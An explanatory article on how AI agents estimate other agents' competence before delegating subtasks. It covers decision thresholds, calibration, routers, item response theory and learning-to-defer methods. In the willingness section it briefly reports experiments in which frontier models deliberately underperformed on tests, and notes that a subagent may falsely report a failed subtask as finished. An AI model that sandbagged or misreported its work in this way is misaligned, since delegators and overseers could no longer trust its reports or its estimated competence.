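# How AI Agents Should Estimate Other Agents' Competence Before Delegating Subtasks

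## What a delegating agent has to estimate

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result and chooses its next step until it finishes the job. Many agents now split a large job into subtasks and pass some of them to other agents, which may run on cheaper or more specialised models. This saves money when the other agent succeeds, but when it fails, either someone notices and redoes the work or the error ends up in the finished product. The delegating agent therefore needs to estimate beforehand how likely each of the others is to succeed, and researchers disagree about how it should do this.

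A *delegator* is any agent that decides whether to hand over a subtask, and to whom. An *orchestrator* is a delegator that splits a job into subtasks and combines the results. The agents or models a delegator could choose are *candidates*, and a candidate that has received a subtask is a *subagent*.

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can only delegate or finish. It never edits a file or opens a web page itself. To delegate, it fills in four fields: an instruction with success criteria, the background the subagent needs, the tools it may use, and the model that will run it. The subagent works from these fields alone and returns a summary, any files it made, and any error messages. The orchestrator reads these and sets the next subtask.

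Filling in the last field, which names the model, requires a guess about competence, and in everyday use that guess is often informal. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, chooses among subagents by reading a short description of each, so Anthropic asks users in its documentation to write clear ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) told a top model to use its judgement in picking a lower-power model for each coding task.

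Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, measured what such a judgement has to capture. Their job was to build a web application from a written list of requirements. The lead model, GLM 5.2, costs $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output; the worker, MiniMax M3, costs $0.30 and $1.20. Each model first built five applications alone. One language model then sorted their steps into nine recurring subtasks, and another scored both models' work on each, out of ten. Five of the nine:

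| Subtask | Lead | Worker | Saving if the worker does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup and styling | 7.2 | 7.2 | 91% |
| Environment setup | 7.4 | 7.8 | 80% |
| Data model and database | 8.5 | 6.8 | 86% |
| Backend logic | 7.1 | 5.2 | 77% |
| Verification | 6.4 | 4.4 | 61% |

On ten new applications, the lead alone scored 70.2 out of 100 and the worker alone scored 46.9. Those totals would not have suggested delegating to the worker, but when the lead had a list of which subtasks to hand over, the pair scored 78.5 at 19% lower cost than the lead alone. The exact gain is uncertain because ten applications is a small sample, and a more cautious setting of the same method scored 65.4, below the lead alone. The differences across subtasks seem more reliable, since no score moved by more than 0.3 when Arya and Jain ran the scoring model four more times.

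*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) found a sharper contrast, in which the same weak model was harmless on some subtasks and harmful on others. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, solved 29 of 50 long coding tasks alone, at $2.11 per task. When a much smaller Qwen model searched the code and ran the tests, Sol again solved 29, and its own cost fell to $0.70 per task. The Qwen model alone solved only five of the 30 tasks it was tested on. MiniCPM5-2B, an even smaller model that fits on a laptop, solved none. It still worked well as an assistant when Sol was instructed to keep the main coding for itself, but without that instruction the pair solved only 22 tasks.

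### Competence on this subtask

The *competence estimate* is the delegator's probability that a particular candidate will complete a particular subtask correctly. A high leaderboard rank is some evidence of this, but often weak evidence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) formally treats AI whose ability varies sharply from task to task, and it describes the ideal case. A user who knew the AI's error on every task would delegate exactly those tasks where the error was below a cutoff, regardless of the AI's average error.

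Competence is also only one of the things a delegator might doubt. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, restate a model of delegation that they had published two years earlier in *Principles of trust for MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). On their account, trust is a set of beliefs that lies behind a decision to delegate. The delegator believes that the other agent can do the task, that it intends to, that it will persist, and that relying on it is better than not relying on it. They turn some of these into a number:

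degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each term is the delegator's confidence in the matching belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opportunity covers outside conditions such as access and resources, and willingness is intention times persistence.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability, against a view they found in economics and game theory that the word adds nothing. They point out that the same probability can have different components. For example, a candidate with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.6 has the same 0.54 probability of success, given full opportunity, as one with ability 0.6 and willingness 0.9. A delegator might improve the odds with the less willing candidate through incentives or closer supervision, but neither does much for an agent that lacks the skill. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a delegator may reasonably rely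 on one candidate and refuse the other, even at the same overall risk.

Multiplying the terms assumes that they are independent, which is hard to reconcile with the same source's remark that an able agent can create its own opportunities. To choose between agents, the delegator has to compare their overall chances of success. Knowing the components of that chance helps the delegator estimate it and see what to fix when it is too low.

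It is unclear how much willingness matters for AI subagents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) judge that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests. Honesty is separate from ability and willingness, since a candidate may have both and still report a failed subtask as finished. The false report doesn't change the candidate's chance of success, but it makes the delegator's estimate of that chance less accurate.

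A delegator can tolerate some difference in values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement in values. Delegating one kind of problem, such as a single bounded subtask, requires far less, because the other agent's greater accuracy or access to better options can outweigh some divergence. People accept this trade-off when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

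### The decision rule

Let V be the value of a correct result. The orchestrator would succeed with probability p_0 at cost c_0 if it did the subtask itself, and candidate j would succeed with probability p_j at cost c_j. It should delegate to j when

p_j·V − c_j > p_0·V − c_0

which is the same as

p_j > p_0 − (c_0 − c_j)/V

When there are several candidates, the delegating agent chooses the option with the highest score, which may be doing the subtask itself. Ruan and colleagues give their orchestrator the same kind of objective, success minus a weighted cost. *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, uses a prompt that instructs the model not to delegate when the extra quality is worth less than the extra cost. Under this rule, the model should delegate to a cheaper but weaker candidate only if the saving is worth at least as much as the lost quality.

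The cost c_j must include writing the brief and reading the result, as well as the candidate's tokens. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that below a certain level of complexity, an agent should do the work itself. Gu and Lin's figures support this. Delegation raised the frontier model's bill in 11% of cases on coding tasks that the model finished alone in fewer than 25 calls, and never on tasks that took it more than 200.

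For example, if V = 10, p_0 = 0.9, c_0 = 3 and c_j = 1, the orchestrator earns 9 − 3 = 6 on average by doing the subtask itself. Delegating earns more when 10·p_j − 1 > 6, which means p_j > 0.70. A candidate can therefore be noticeably worse at the subtask than the orchestrator and still be the better choice, because c_j is lower than c_0.

An error in estimating p_j causes a loss only when it changes the orchestrator's choice, which here means that the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.70. Suppose the orchestrator estimates 0.8 and the true value is 0.6. It delegates and earns 5 on average instead of the 6 it could have had, a loss of 1.0 per task. If it estimates 0.95 and the true value is 0.8, it loses nothing, because delegating was still the right choice. When an error does change the choice, the loss is V times the distance from the true value to the threshold,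 so an orchestrator that estimates 0.99 when the true value is 0.69 loses only 0.1 per task.

This is reassuring about any single decision, but much less so about a long run of them. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an agent either acts or passes the case to a human. If human effort costs 1 and an error costs 10, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 0.9. The paper proves that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. A bias that does not change one decision will change another where the true probability is closer to the threshold.

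The direction of the error matters too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a human worker who uses AI. In that model, overestimating the AI may lead to over-reliance, and underestimating it may lead to under-reliance. Castelfranchi and Falcone had already noted that too much trust leads to incompetent helpers and lax control, while too little leads to missed opportunities and excessive checking. A delegator can learn from the failures that over-reliance produces, but it gets no such evidence about a candidate that never receives the subtask.

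People tend to forget p_0, the delegator's own chance of success. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *trust calibration* for matching the trust placed in an agent to its true capabilities, and they include the delegator's knowledge of its own capabilities. Suppose the orchestrator in the example believes its chance is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. The true threshold is then 0.50. A candidate at 0.6 would earn 5 against the orchestrator's own 4, but the orchestrator turns it down because it overestimates itself. This mistake may be common, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. They also describe the opposite mistake, where a strong delegator presumes that a weaker agent has a skill it lacks, and the weaker agent, trained to follow instructions, does not object.

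### Calibration and discrimination

A delegating agent's estimates should have both good calibration and good discrimination. Estimates are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match observed success rates, so that about 80% of the subtasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate subtasks that succeed from those that fail, even if the estimates are too high or too low on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the two separately for AI agents and links poor calibration to users who trust too much or defer unnecessarily.

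An estimator can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose there are 100 subtasks with the values and costs above, and a candidate would succeed on 80 of them. An estimator that gives 0.8 for every subtask is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which ones will succeed. Another estimator gives 0.6 for each of the 80 that will succeed and 0.3 for each of the 20 that will fail. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its estimates are far too low on average.

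With the threshold at 0.70, an orchestrator using the constant 0.8 delegates everything and earns 700 in total. With the flawless sorter it delegates nothing, because 0.6 is below the threshold, and earns only 600. If someone checks the sorter against past results, finds that 0.6 means "will succeed" and corrects the scale, the orchestrator delegates the 80 subtasks that will succeed, keeps the other 20 and earns 840. Past results can often repair calibration in this way, but they cannot make the constant estimator useful for sorting, because it gives every subtask the same number.

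### How good the estimate has to be

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that affect delegation. Verifiability, reversibility and criticality most affect how precise the delegator's estimate must be.

Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the result. Suppose the orchestrator can test the candidate's work for 0.5, with a test that never errs, and can redo the subtask itself after a failure. Delegating is then worthwhile whenever p_j exceeds 0.375, down from 0.70. A rough estimate of p_j is enough because the test catches the mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly verifiable work, such as formally verified code, can be delegated without trust, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They propose that an orchestrator keep splitting a job until each piece matches a check it can run. They offer no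 experiment to support this design principle, and some work cannot be split into checkable pieces.

The lower threshold is also appropriate only if a failed attempt can be undone, which is true of drafting an email but not of sending it. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically reassign a reversible subtask after a failure. If the subtask is irreversible and critical, they want the system to stop at once or call a human.

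Criticality, or the stakes, affects the threshold through the damage a failure does. If a failure destroys 30 units of value on top of the missing result, whoever causes it, and no check is available, the threshold in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Delegating to a candidate that sits 0.1 below the threshold then loses 4 units instead of 1. As the damage grows, the threshold approaches p_0 and the price difference stops mattering. Castelfranchi and Falcone would also let a delegator rule out some options because the possible damage is intolerable, however small its probability.

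Improving an estimate also takes effort, so Castelfranchi and Falcone advise agents to stop gathering evidence about a candidate once the next piece would take more effort than it is worth to the decision. An agent reaches that point almost immediately when the subtask is small, checkable, and reversible.

Proposals for estimating competence fall into six groups. A delegator can predict success from the task and past results, learn from examples when to defer to an outside expert, let a cheap candidate try and then check its answer, ask the candidate how well it will do, keep a record of each agent's past work, or rely on the orchestrating model's judgement. Supporters of these proposals disagree about how far an agent's success can be predicted before it starts, how much harm a wrong estimate does further down a chain of agents, and how to test the estimates.

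## Predicting success from the task and past results

The most direct evidence about a candidate is how it did on similar work. A *router* is a program that uses such evidence to pick a model for a task before any model has attempted it. Arya and Jain relied on the same kind of evidence for their list of subtasks to delegate.

When past results exist, routing is hard to beat on price because the delegator doesn't pay for failed attempts and the prediction costs almost nothing. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built four routers that chose between GPT-4 and a cheaper model, and the most expensive router added at most 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4's answers. If someone checked the earlier work, the estimate is also based on what the candidate achieved, so the candidate's overconfidence doesn't affect it.

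A typical router then applies much the same decision rule as before, so designs differ mainly in how they predict success.

### Classifiers and nearest neighbours

One approach is to train a classifier for each candidate agent. A developer runs the agent on thousands of tasks with known answers, marks each result right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark from the text of the task. For a new task, the classifier outputs a probability that the agent will succeed, which is the competence estimate a delegator needs.

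In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model as a classifier to predict the success of 15 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on about 16,000 questions. They measured discrimination using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The classifier averaged 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, but training it took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted.

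*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) describes nearest-neighbour lookup, which needs no training. The router first converts every logged task into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then embeds the new task and finds the k logged tasks with the closest embeddings. It predicts each candidate's score and cost by averaging that candidate's scores and costs on those k tasks.

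Suppose an orchestrator needs someone to write a database migration, and a correct one is worth 10. It looks up the ten most similar subtasks in its log, all of which it and two candidates have attempted. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Successes on the 10 nearest subtasks | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator itself | 9 | 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Candidate A | 8 | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
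| Candidate B | 5 | 0.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

The orchestrator delegates to A, but it shouldn't be very confident. With eight successes out of ten, the standard error is about 0.13, so A's true rate could easily be below 0.70, where delegating is no longer worthwhile. A hundred neighbours would reduce the standard error to 0.04, but many of them would be less similar to the migration. Still, 100 neighbours usually gave better results than 10 in Li's tests.

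The method works only if a candidate performs similarly on tasks with similar embeddings. Li tested this on pairs of questions and found that the further apart two questions were, the less the models' scores on them agreed, with a correlation of −0.82 on a set of science questions and −0.88 on grade-school mathematics. Li first grouped the pairs by distance, which averages out differences between individual pairs, so a single neighbour is a less reliable guide than these figures suggest. Still, the simple lookup did about as well as far more elaborate routers, and *The Routing Plateau* (2026) later found a similar result.

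Lookup also provides two warning signs that a delegator can check before it acts. If even the nearest logged tasks are unusually far from the new one, the log is little help in predicting its result. If the neighbours' results differ, the embedding has missed a difference between the tasks, and the average hides it. Li recommends caution or a fallback in both cases.

### Ranking models by human preference

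Open-ended work often has no known answer to check against. Ong and colleagues instead used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. They had about 80,000 votes, but few compared any given pair of models, so they sorted the models into ten tiers. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

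One of their routers uses *matrix factorisation*, a technique from film recommendation. It learns a hidden score δ for each combination of model and prompt, and computes

P(strong wins) = σ(δ(strong, prompt) − δ(weak, prompt))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The prompt goes to the strong model when this probability reaches a threshold the operator sets. A higher threshold sends more prompts to the weak model and saves more money.

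After Ong and colleagues added comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data, this router could close half the quality gap between the two models on a set of open-ended questions by sending 13% of prompts to GPT-4, compared with 49% when prompts were chosen at random. But when trained on the Arena votes alone, all four routers performed close to random on academic exam questions and school mathematics, which resemble few Arena prompts. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, reduced the GPT-4 calls needed on the exam by roughly a fifth.

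RouteLLM is now mainly of historical interest. When Massa and Cristofanilli (*Brick*, 2026) used its public version to choose among three newer models, it sent nearly every query to the most expensive one.

A more basic limitation of preference routing for delegation is that it estimates a candidate's chance of beating another, which differs from its chance of succeeding at the task. Two candidates that each succeed 95% of the time would split the votes about evenly, and so would two that each succeed 5% of the time. The win probability is about 0.5 in both cases, but a delegator should use only the first pair.

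### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory comes from psychological testing, where it separates how able a test-taker is from how hard each question is. Its common two-parameter form is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. Testers call a the discrimination of a question, which is a property of the task and not of anyone's estimates.

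For a worked decision, again with invented numbers, let the orchestrator have ability 2.5 and cost 3, and the candidate ability 1.5 and cost 1. A correct result is worth 10. On a subtask with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the candidate's chance is σ(1.5 × 1.5) = σ(2.25) = 0.90. The orchestrator's is σ(3.75) = 0.98. Delegating earns 9.0 − 1 = 8.0 on average, and doing the work itself earns 9.8 − 3 = 6.8, so the orchestrator delegates. Changing the subtask changes the decision:

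| Subtask | a | b | Candidate's p | Orchestrator's p | Delegating earns | Doing it itself earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Hard, but barely separates them | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The last row might represent a subtask where success depends mostly on luck, such as guessing a client's taste in logos. The orchestrator's extra ability hardly helps there, so it isn't worth paying for.

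The values of θ have meaning only relative to the tasks and models used to estimate them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so whoever fits the statistical model must set them by convention. An ability of 1.5 from one set of tests is therefore not directly comparable with 1.5 from another.

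A single ability number also gives the same ranking on every task. If a is positive, the agent with the higher θ always has the higher chance of success, so a single number cannot describe Arya and Jain's cheap worker, which beat the lead at environment setup. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 25 abilities per model. Each task has 25 matching weights, and the router multiplies each ability by its weight, adds up the products and subtracts the difficulty.

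Another problem with ordinary item response models is that they learn a question's difficulty from answers to that question. A delegator's subtask is new, so no such answers exist. Song, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the weights and the difficulty from the task's embedding.

Tests of the router covered 20 models and 12 sets of questions. On familiar kinds of question, it answered 80.7% correctly for $0.42, while GPT-4o alone answered 77.5% for $12.93. Most of that gain probably did not require predictions for individual tasks. DeepSeek-Chat alone averaged 81% on the training questions, at less than a thirtieth of GPT-4o's price for output, so a table of averages would have been enough to identify a cheap and capable model. The difficulty estimates also let the router divide the work by sending 99% of the easiest questions to an even cheaper Qwen model and 80% of the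 hardest to DeepSeek-Chat.

### Capability profiles

A delegator can also sort tasks into types and score each candidate on each type. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) groups Chatbot Arena prompts into 30 clusters by similarity and computes the share of comparisons each model won in each cluster. For a new request, the system guesses the cluster, lets the user correct the guess, and picks the model with the highest win rate there. If ties are common in that cluster, it takes precautions such as asking a clarifying question or having the second-best model audit the answer.

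Such a profile is easy to read and correct. Gu found that cluster labels improved predictions of which answer people would prefer, but did not test whether the full procedure leads to better delegation. A model's win rates also depend on which opponents it faced. The tie rate is even harder to interpret, because voters may declare a tie between two excellent answers or two useless ones.

Massa and Cristofanilli object to sorting queries by topic at all, because difficulty varies so much within a topic. A request for a simple calculator and a research problem may both count as mathematics, and the research problem may be the shorter text. Their router, built for a company that hosts models, scores each model on six abilities and estimates the difficulty of each query. At its highest-quality setting, it answered 77.0% of their test queries correctly, compared with 75.0% for the best single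 model.

Zhou and colleagues take this approach furthest with a method called ADeLe. A language model follows a written guide to rate each task's demands from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences and understanding other people's beliefs. A candidate's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a candidate has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the method predicts failure and identifies the shortfall on the second scale as the reason. Unlike θ, these abilities do not change when someone adds other models to the comparison.

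The volume scale is especially relevant to an orchestrator. Ten simple additions in one exercise are no harder than one, but each addition increases the chance of a mistake somewhere in the exercise. Splitting a job reduces the volume of each piece, so a candidate that fails the whole job may still be reliable on the parts.

To turn the ratings into probabilities, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them and on a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. After four seconds of training per model, it matched the fine-tuned Llama on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.84. On tasks left out of the training data, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama. On benchmarks left out entirely, its score fell to 0.75, although its probabilities were still only about 0.04 away from the observed success rates. The test questions included little interactive, agent-like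 work, so performance on long subtasks may be less predictable.

### Placing a new model

A newly released model has no logged results, and running it on every task in the existing log may be expensive. Matrix factorisation can reduce the number of tasks it must be run on. The known scores are placed in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, and most cells are empty. The method gives every model and every task a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a model's list with a task's list reproduces the known score. Once the task lists are fixed, the router needs only enough results from a new model to work out that model's list, and can then predict its scores on the remaining tasks.

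*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts models' results on long agent tests from their scores on short questions that involve no agent. It uses data from 14 models with scores on both kinds of test. From 19 sets of short questions, it selects about 100 whose scores best track the models' results on a given agent benchmark, then fits a linear regression to predict those results from the scores. Predicting a new model's result requires running it on only those 100 or so questions.

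In a test, the method predicted each model's score from the data on the others, with an average error below four percentage points. It ranked about 85% of pairs of models correctly. The savings are large, since running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-Bench Verified costs about $600, while most of the short questions cost less than two cents each.

PACE predicts an average over a whole benchmark, so its prediction doesn't differentiate between coding subtasks. The average is still a reasonable starting value until results on particular kinds of subtask accumulate.

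A written description of a model is a weak substitute for testing it. Song, Huang and colleagues trained their router without data from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then had it predict that model's results from a short profile of its developer, release date and main features. The AUROC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Routing inside an agent's run

The most suitable model can change from step to step during an agent's run. *Agentic Routing* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, the maker of the agent system OpenSquilla, describes a router that chooses a model again at each step. The router considers the task, how much text the agent has accumulated, which tool calls failed, and whether the latest check passed. It sends trivial steps straight to a cheap model. For other steps, it estimates the ability needed, raises the estimate when an error would be hard to undo, and picks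 the cheapest model it predicts will be good enough.

*Agentic Routing* defines cost and success over the whole run rather than for each step, because a cheap model's mistake may cause retries and repairs several steps later. This makes it harder to learn from the results, since a failed run doesn't show which step caused the failure. Intermediate signals, such as a passing unit test, help narrow it down.

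For each decision, the log records the state of the run, the models available, the one chosen, what followed and the total cost. It doesn't show how the other models would have done. TokenRhythm addresses this by trying other models on a sample of steps and giving rare choices more weight in training. If a router sent only one in ten difficult steps to the cheap model, each of those results would count ten times.

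On PinchBench, a set of practical agent tasks, the released router scored 93.1 at about $0.02 per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone in the same agent system scored 94.3 at $0.16. On DRACO, which tests long research reports, the router scored 52.3 at $0.37 and Opus scored 52.4 at $0.66. The router was much cheaper than Opus for almost the same quality. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the cheaper models available to the router on DRACO, scored 50.3 alone at $0.13, so the choice between them depends on whether two extra points are worth another $0.24. TokenRhythm did not compare the router with one that chooses a model once per task in the same system, so it is unclear how much the step-by-step information contributes.

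### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI brought routing to hundreds of millions of people in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a set of models behind a router. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it required, and instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour. OpenAI did not disclose its architecture or training.

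Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance after the launch and that many people blamed the router. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

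Without published accuracy figures, we can tell little from this history about how well the router predicted success. It does illustrate a problem with learning from users' behaviour, because the data look the same whether a user accepts a wrong answer or a right one. An orchestrator can collect better data by running tests on its subagents' work.

### What the log has to contain

A router needs checked outcomes for every candidate it might choose, on tasks like the new one. Li trained routers on one set of questions and tested them on others. On a 100-point scale that combines quality and cost, nearest-neighbour lookup lost 2.6 points and a matrix factorisation router lost 6.7. Real subtasks may differ from the logged ones more than Li's question sets differed from each other. Most of this evidence comes from short benchmark questions, whereas an orchestrator writes its own instructions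 and may invent a kind of subtask that nobody has logged.

The candidate and its tools also have to be the same as when the log was made. In TokenRhythm's DRACO tests, Opus 4.8 scored 52.4 with one web search provider and 59.1 with another. A log that records only the model's name would mix these results together. It would also mix results from old and new versions if a provider updated the model without renaming it. To avoid this, a delegator can record the version and tools with each result, and rerun a small fixed set of tests whenever either changes.

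## Learning when to hand work to a better-placed expert

*Learning to defer* trains a predictor together with a rule for when to hand an input to an outside expert, which may be a person or another model. For each input, the system compares its own chance of being right with each expert's. Because training accounts for the experts' abilities, the predictor can also concentrate on the inputs they handle badly. A router, by contrast, treats every model's abilities as fixed, including the delegator's own.

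### From rejecting to deferring

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. The system answers if the probability of its most likely answer reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, as it did for the agent in *Act or Escalate?* that could pass a case to a human. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

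Chow's rule does not account for who handles a rejected input. To correct this, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on non-pigmented cases, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on those cases, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is the special case of deferral in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input.

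Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explained why the predictor and the deferral rule should be trained together. Suppose the data contains two groups, the classifier can only draw straight lines, and an expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the classifier trains alone, it tries to fit both groups and may fit neither. If it trains with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A delegator trained this way doesn't need to be good at work that its experts do well.

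### The rule for several experts

Suppose an input x has K possible answers, of which one is right, and there are J experts. Let η_k(x) be the probability that answer k is right, and α_j(x) the probability that expert j will give the right answer. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state the rule that makes the fewest errors:

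- if max_k η_k(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x), give the most likely answer;
- otherwise, defer to the expert with the highest α_j(x).

Statisticians call this the *Bayes rule*, meaning the best possible decision given the true probabilities. It is the earlier decision rule with equal costs, where max_k η_k is the delegator's p_0 and α_j is the candidate's p_j. If expert j charges a fee, the system measures the fee in units where an error costs 1 and subtracts it from α_j before comparing.

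The η values add up to 1 because only one answer is right, but the α values can add up to much more because several experts can be right about the same input. This difference causes most of the problems in training.

### Why training needs a substitute for the error count

Nobody knows the true η and α, so the system has to learn them from examples that record the right answer and each expert's answer. Developers train the system by minimising a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the number of errors. Minimising the number of errors directly is difficult because a tiny adjustment to the system usually changes no decision, so the error count stays the same whichever way the system is adjusted.

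A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it also produces the best possible decisions. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes. Consistency assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the model is restricted to a particular kind, training with this surrogate or several of its successors may not find a model that decides perfectly, even if one of that kind exists.

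Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more answer. With several experts, the system gives a score to each of the K answers and J experts, and converts the scores into shares q that add up to 1. For an example whose right answer is y, the loss is

−log q_y − Σ log q_j, summed over the experts j that were right.

Training raises the share of the right answer and the share of every correct expert. These shares compete because one can grow only if others shrink.

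### What goes wrong when experts share one scale

Montreuil and colleagues show that, at the minimum of this loss, the shares are

(η, α) / (1 + Σ_j α_j).

Suppose the system's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the only expert has a 0.8 chance. The shares are 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. If two exact copies of the expert join, the divisor becomes 3.4 and the shares fall to 0.18 and 0.24, although nobody's ability has changed.

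The numbers are still in the right order, so the system still defers, but they are no longer probabilities. An orchestrator that took 0.24 as the expert's chance of success and applied the earlier threshold of 0.70 would refuse an expert it should use.

The delegator can in principle recover the true value by dividing an expert's share by the total share of the K answers, here 0.44/0.56 = 0.8. But training rarely reaches the exact minimum, so the result can exceed 1. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tried this with a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The estimated chance that the expert was right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even with the estimates capped at 100%, the average calibration error was 7.58 percentage points. Their alternative, which trains a separate yes-or-no predictor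 for each answer and for the expert, had an error of 3.01 points. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the invalid estimates to the symmetry of the loss rather than the conversion into shares, and designed an asymmetric loss that gives valid ones.

Extra experts can also make the system's own answers worse. If the second most likely answer in the example has a probability of 0.3, it trails the best answer by 0.3. On the shared scale, that gap shrinks to 0.17 with one expert and 0.09 with three, so the system confuses the two answers more easily. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, using simulated experts that each knew a few breeds of dog. Going from four experts to 20 added knowledge of new breeds, but the whole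 system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues credit only one correct expert per example, the one that already has the highest score. With this change, the error rate fell from 42.1% to 41.3% as more experts joined.

Montreuil and colleagues object that this winner-take-all training suppresses other experts that were also right. Suppose a generalist and a specialist both answer correctly, and the generalist's score is slightly higher. Training raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's, as if the specialist had been wrong. This widens the generalist's lead and makes it more likely to win again. In a simulation with a rare specialist, a system trained this way never chose the specialist on inputs where several experts were right, while Montreuil and colleagues' own method chose it 99.4% of the time. Picking another correct expert does no harm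 on those inputs, but the specialist's low score may carry over to similar inputs that only the specialist would get right.

Liu and colleagues do prove that their method is consistent, provided that one expert is the best and adds more to the group's combined coverage than any other would. This does not contradict the objection, because the proof describes the minimum of the loss and the suppression happens before training reaches it. The condition also fails if the best expert has exact copies. Even when the condition holds, the proof shows only that the method recovers the best expert's accuracy, which is little use to a delegator when that expert is unavailable.

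### Separate estimates for each expert

Montreuil and colleagues put the K answers on one scale, where they belong, and give each expert its own yes-or-no predictor. Let p be the estimated probabilities of the answers, and u_j the estimated chance that expert j will be right. Let t_j be 1 if expert j was right on the training example and 0 if it was wrong. The loss is

−log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)],

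where λ sets how much the experts count in training. At the minimum, p equals η and u equals α. The example gives 0.6 for the system and 0.8 for the expert, and each copy of the expert also gets 0.8. A correct expert's score always rises, whatever the other experts did.

Compared with the best possible decisions, decisions based on these estimates provably lower the chance of a right answer by at most twice the largest estimation error. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the loss is at most 0.10.

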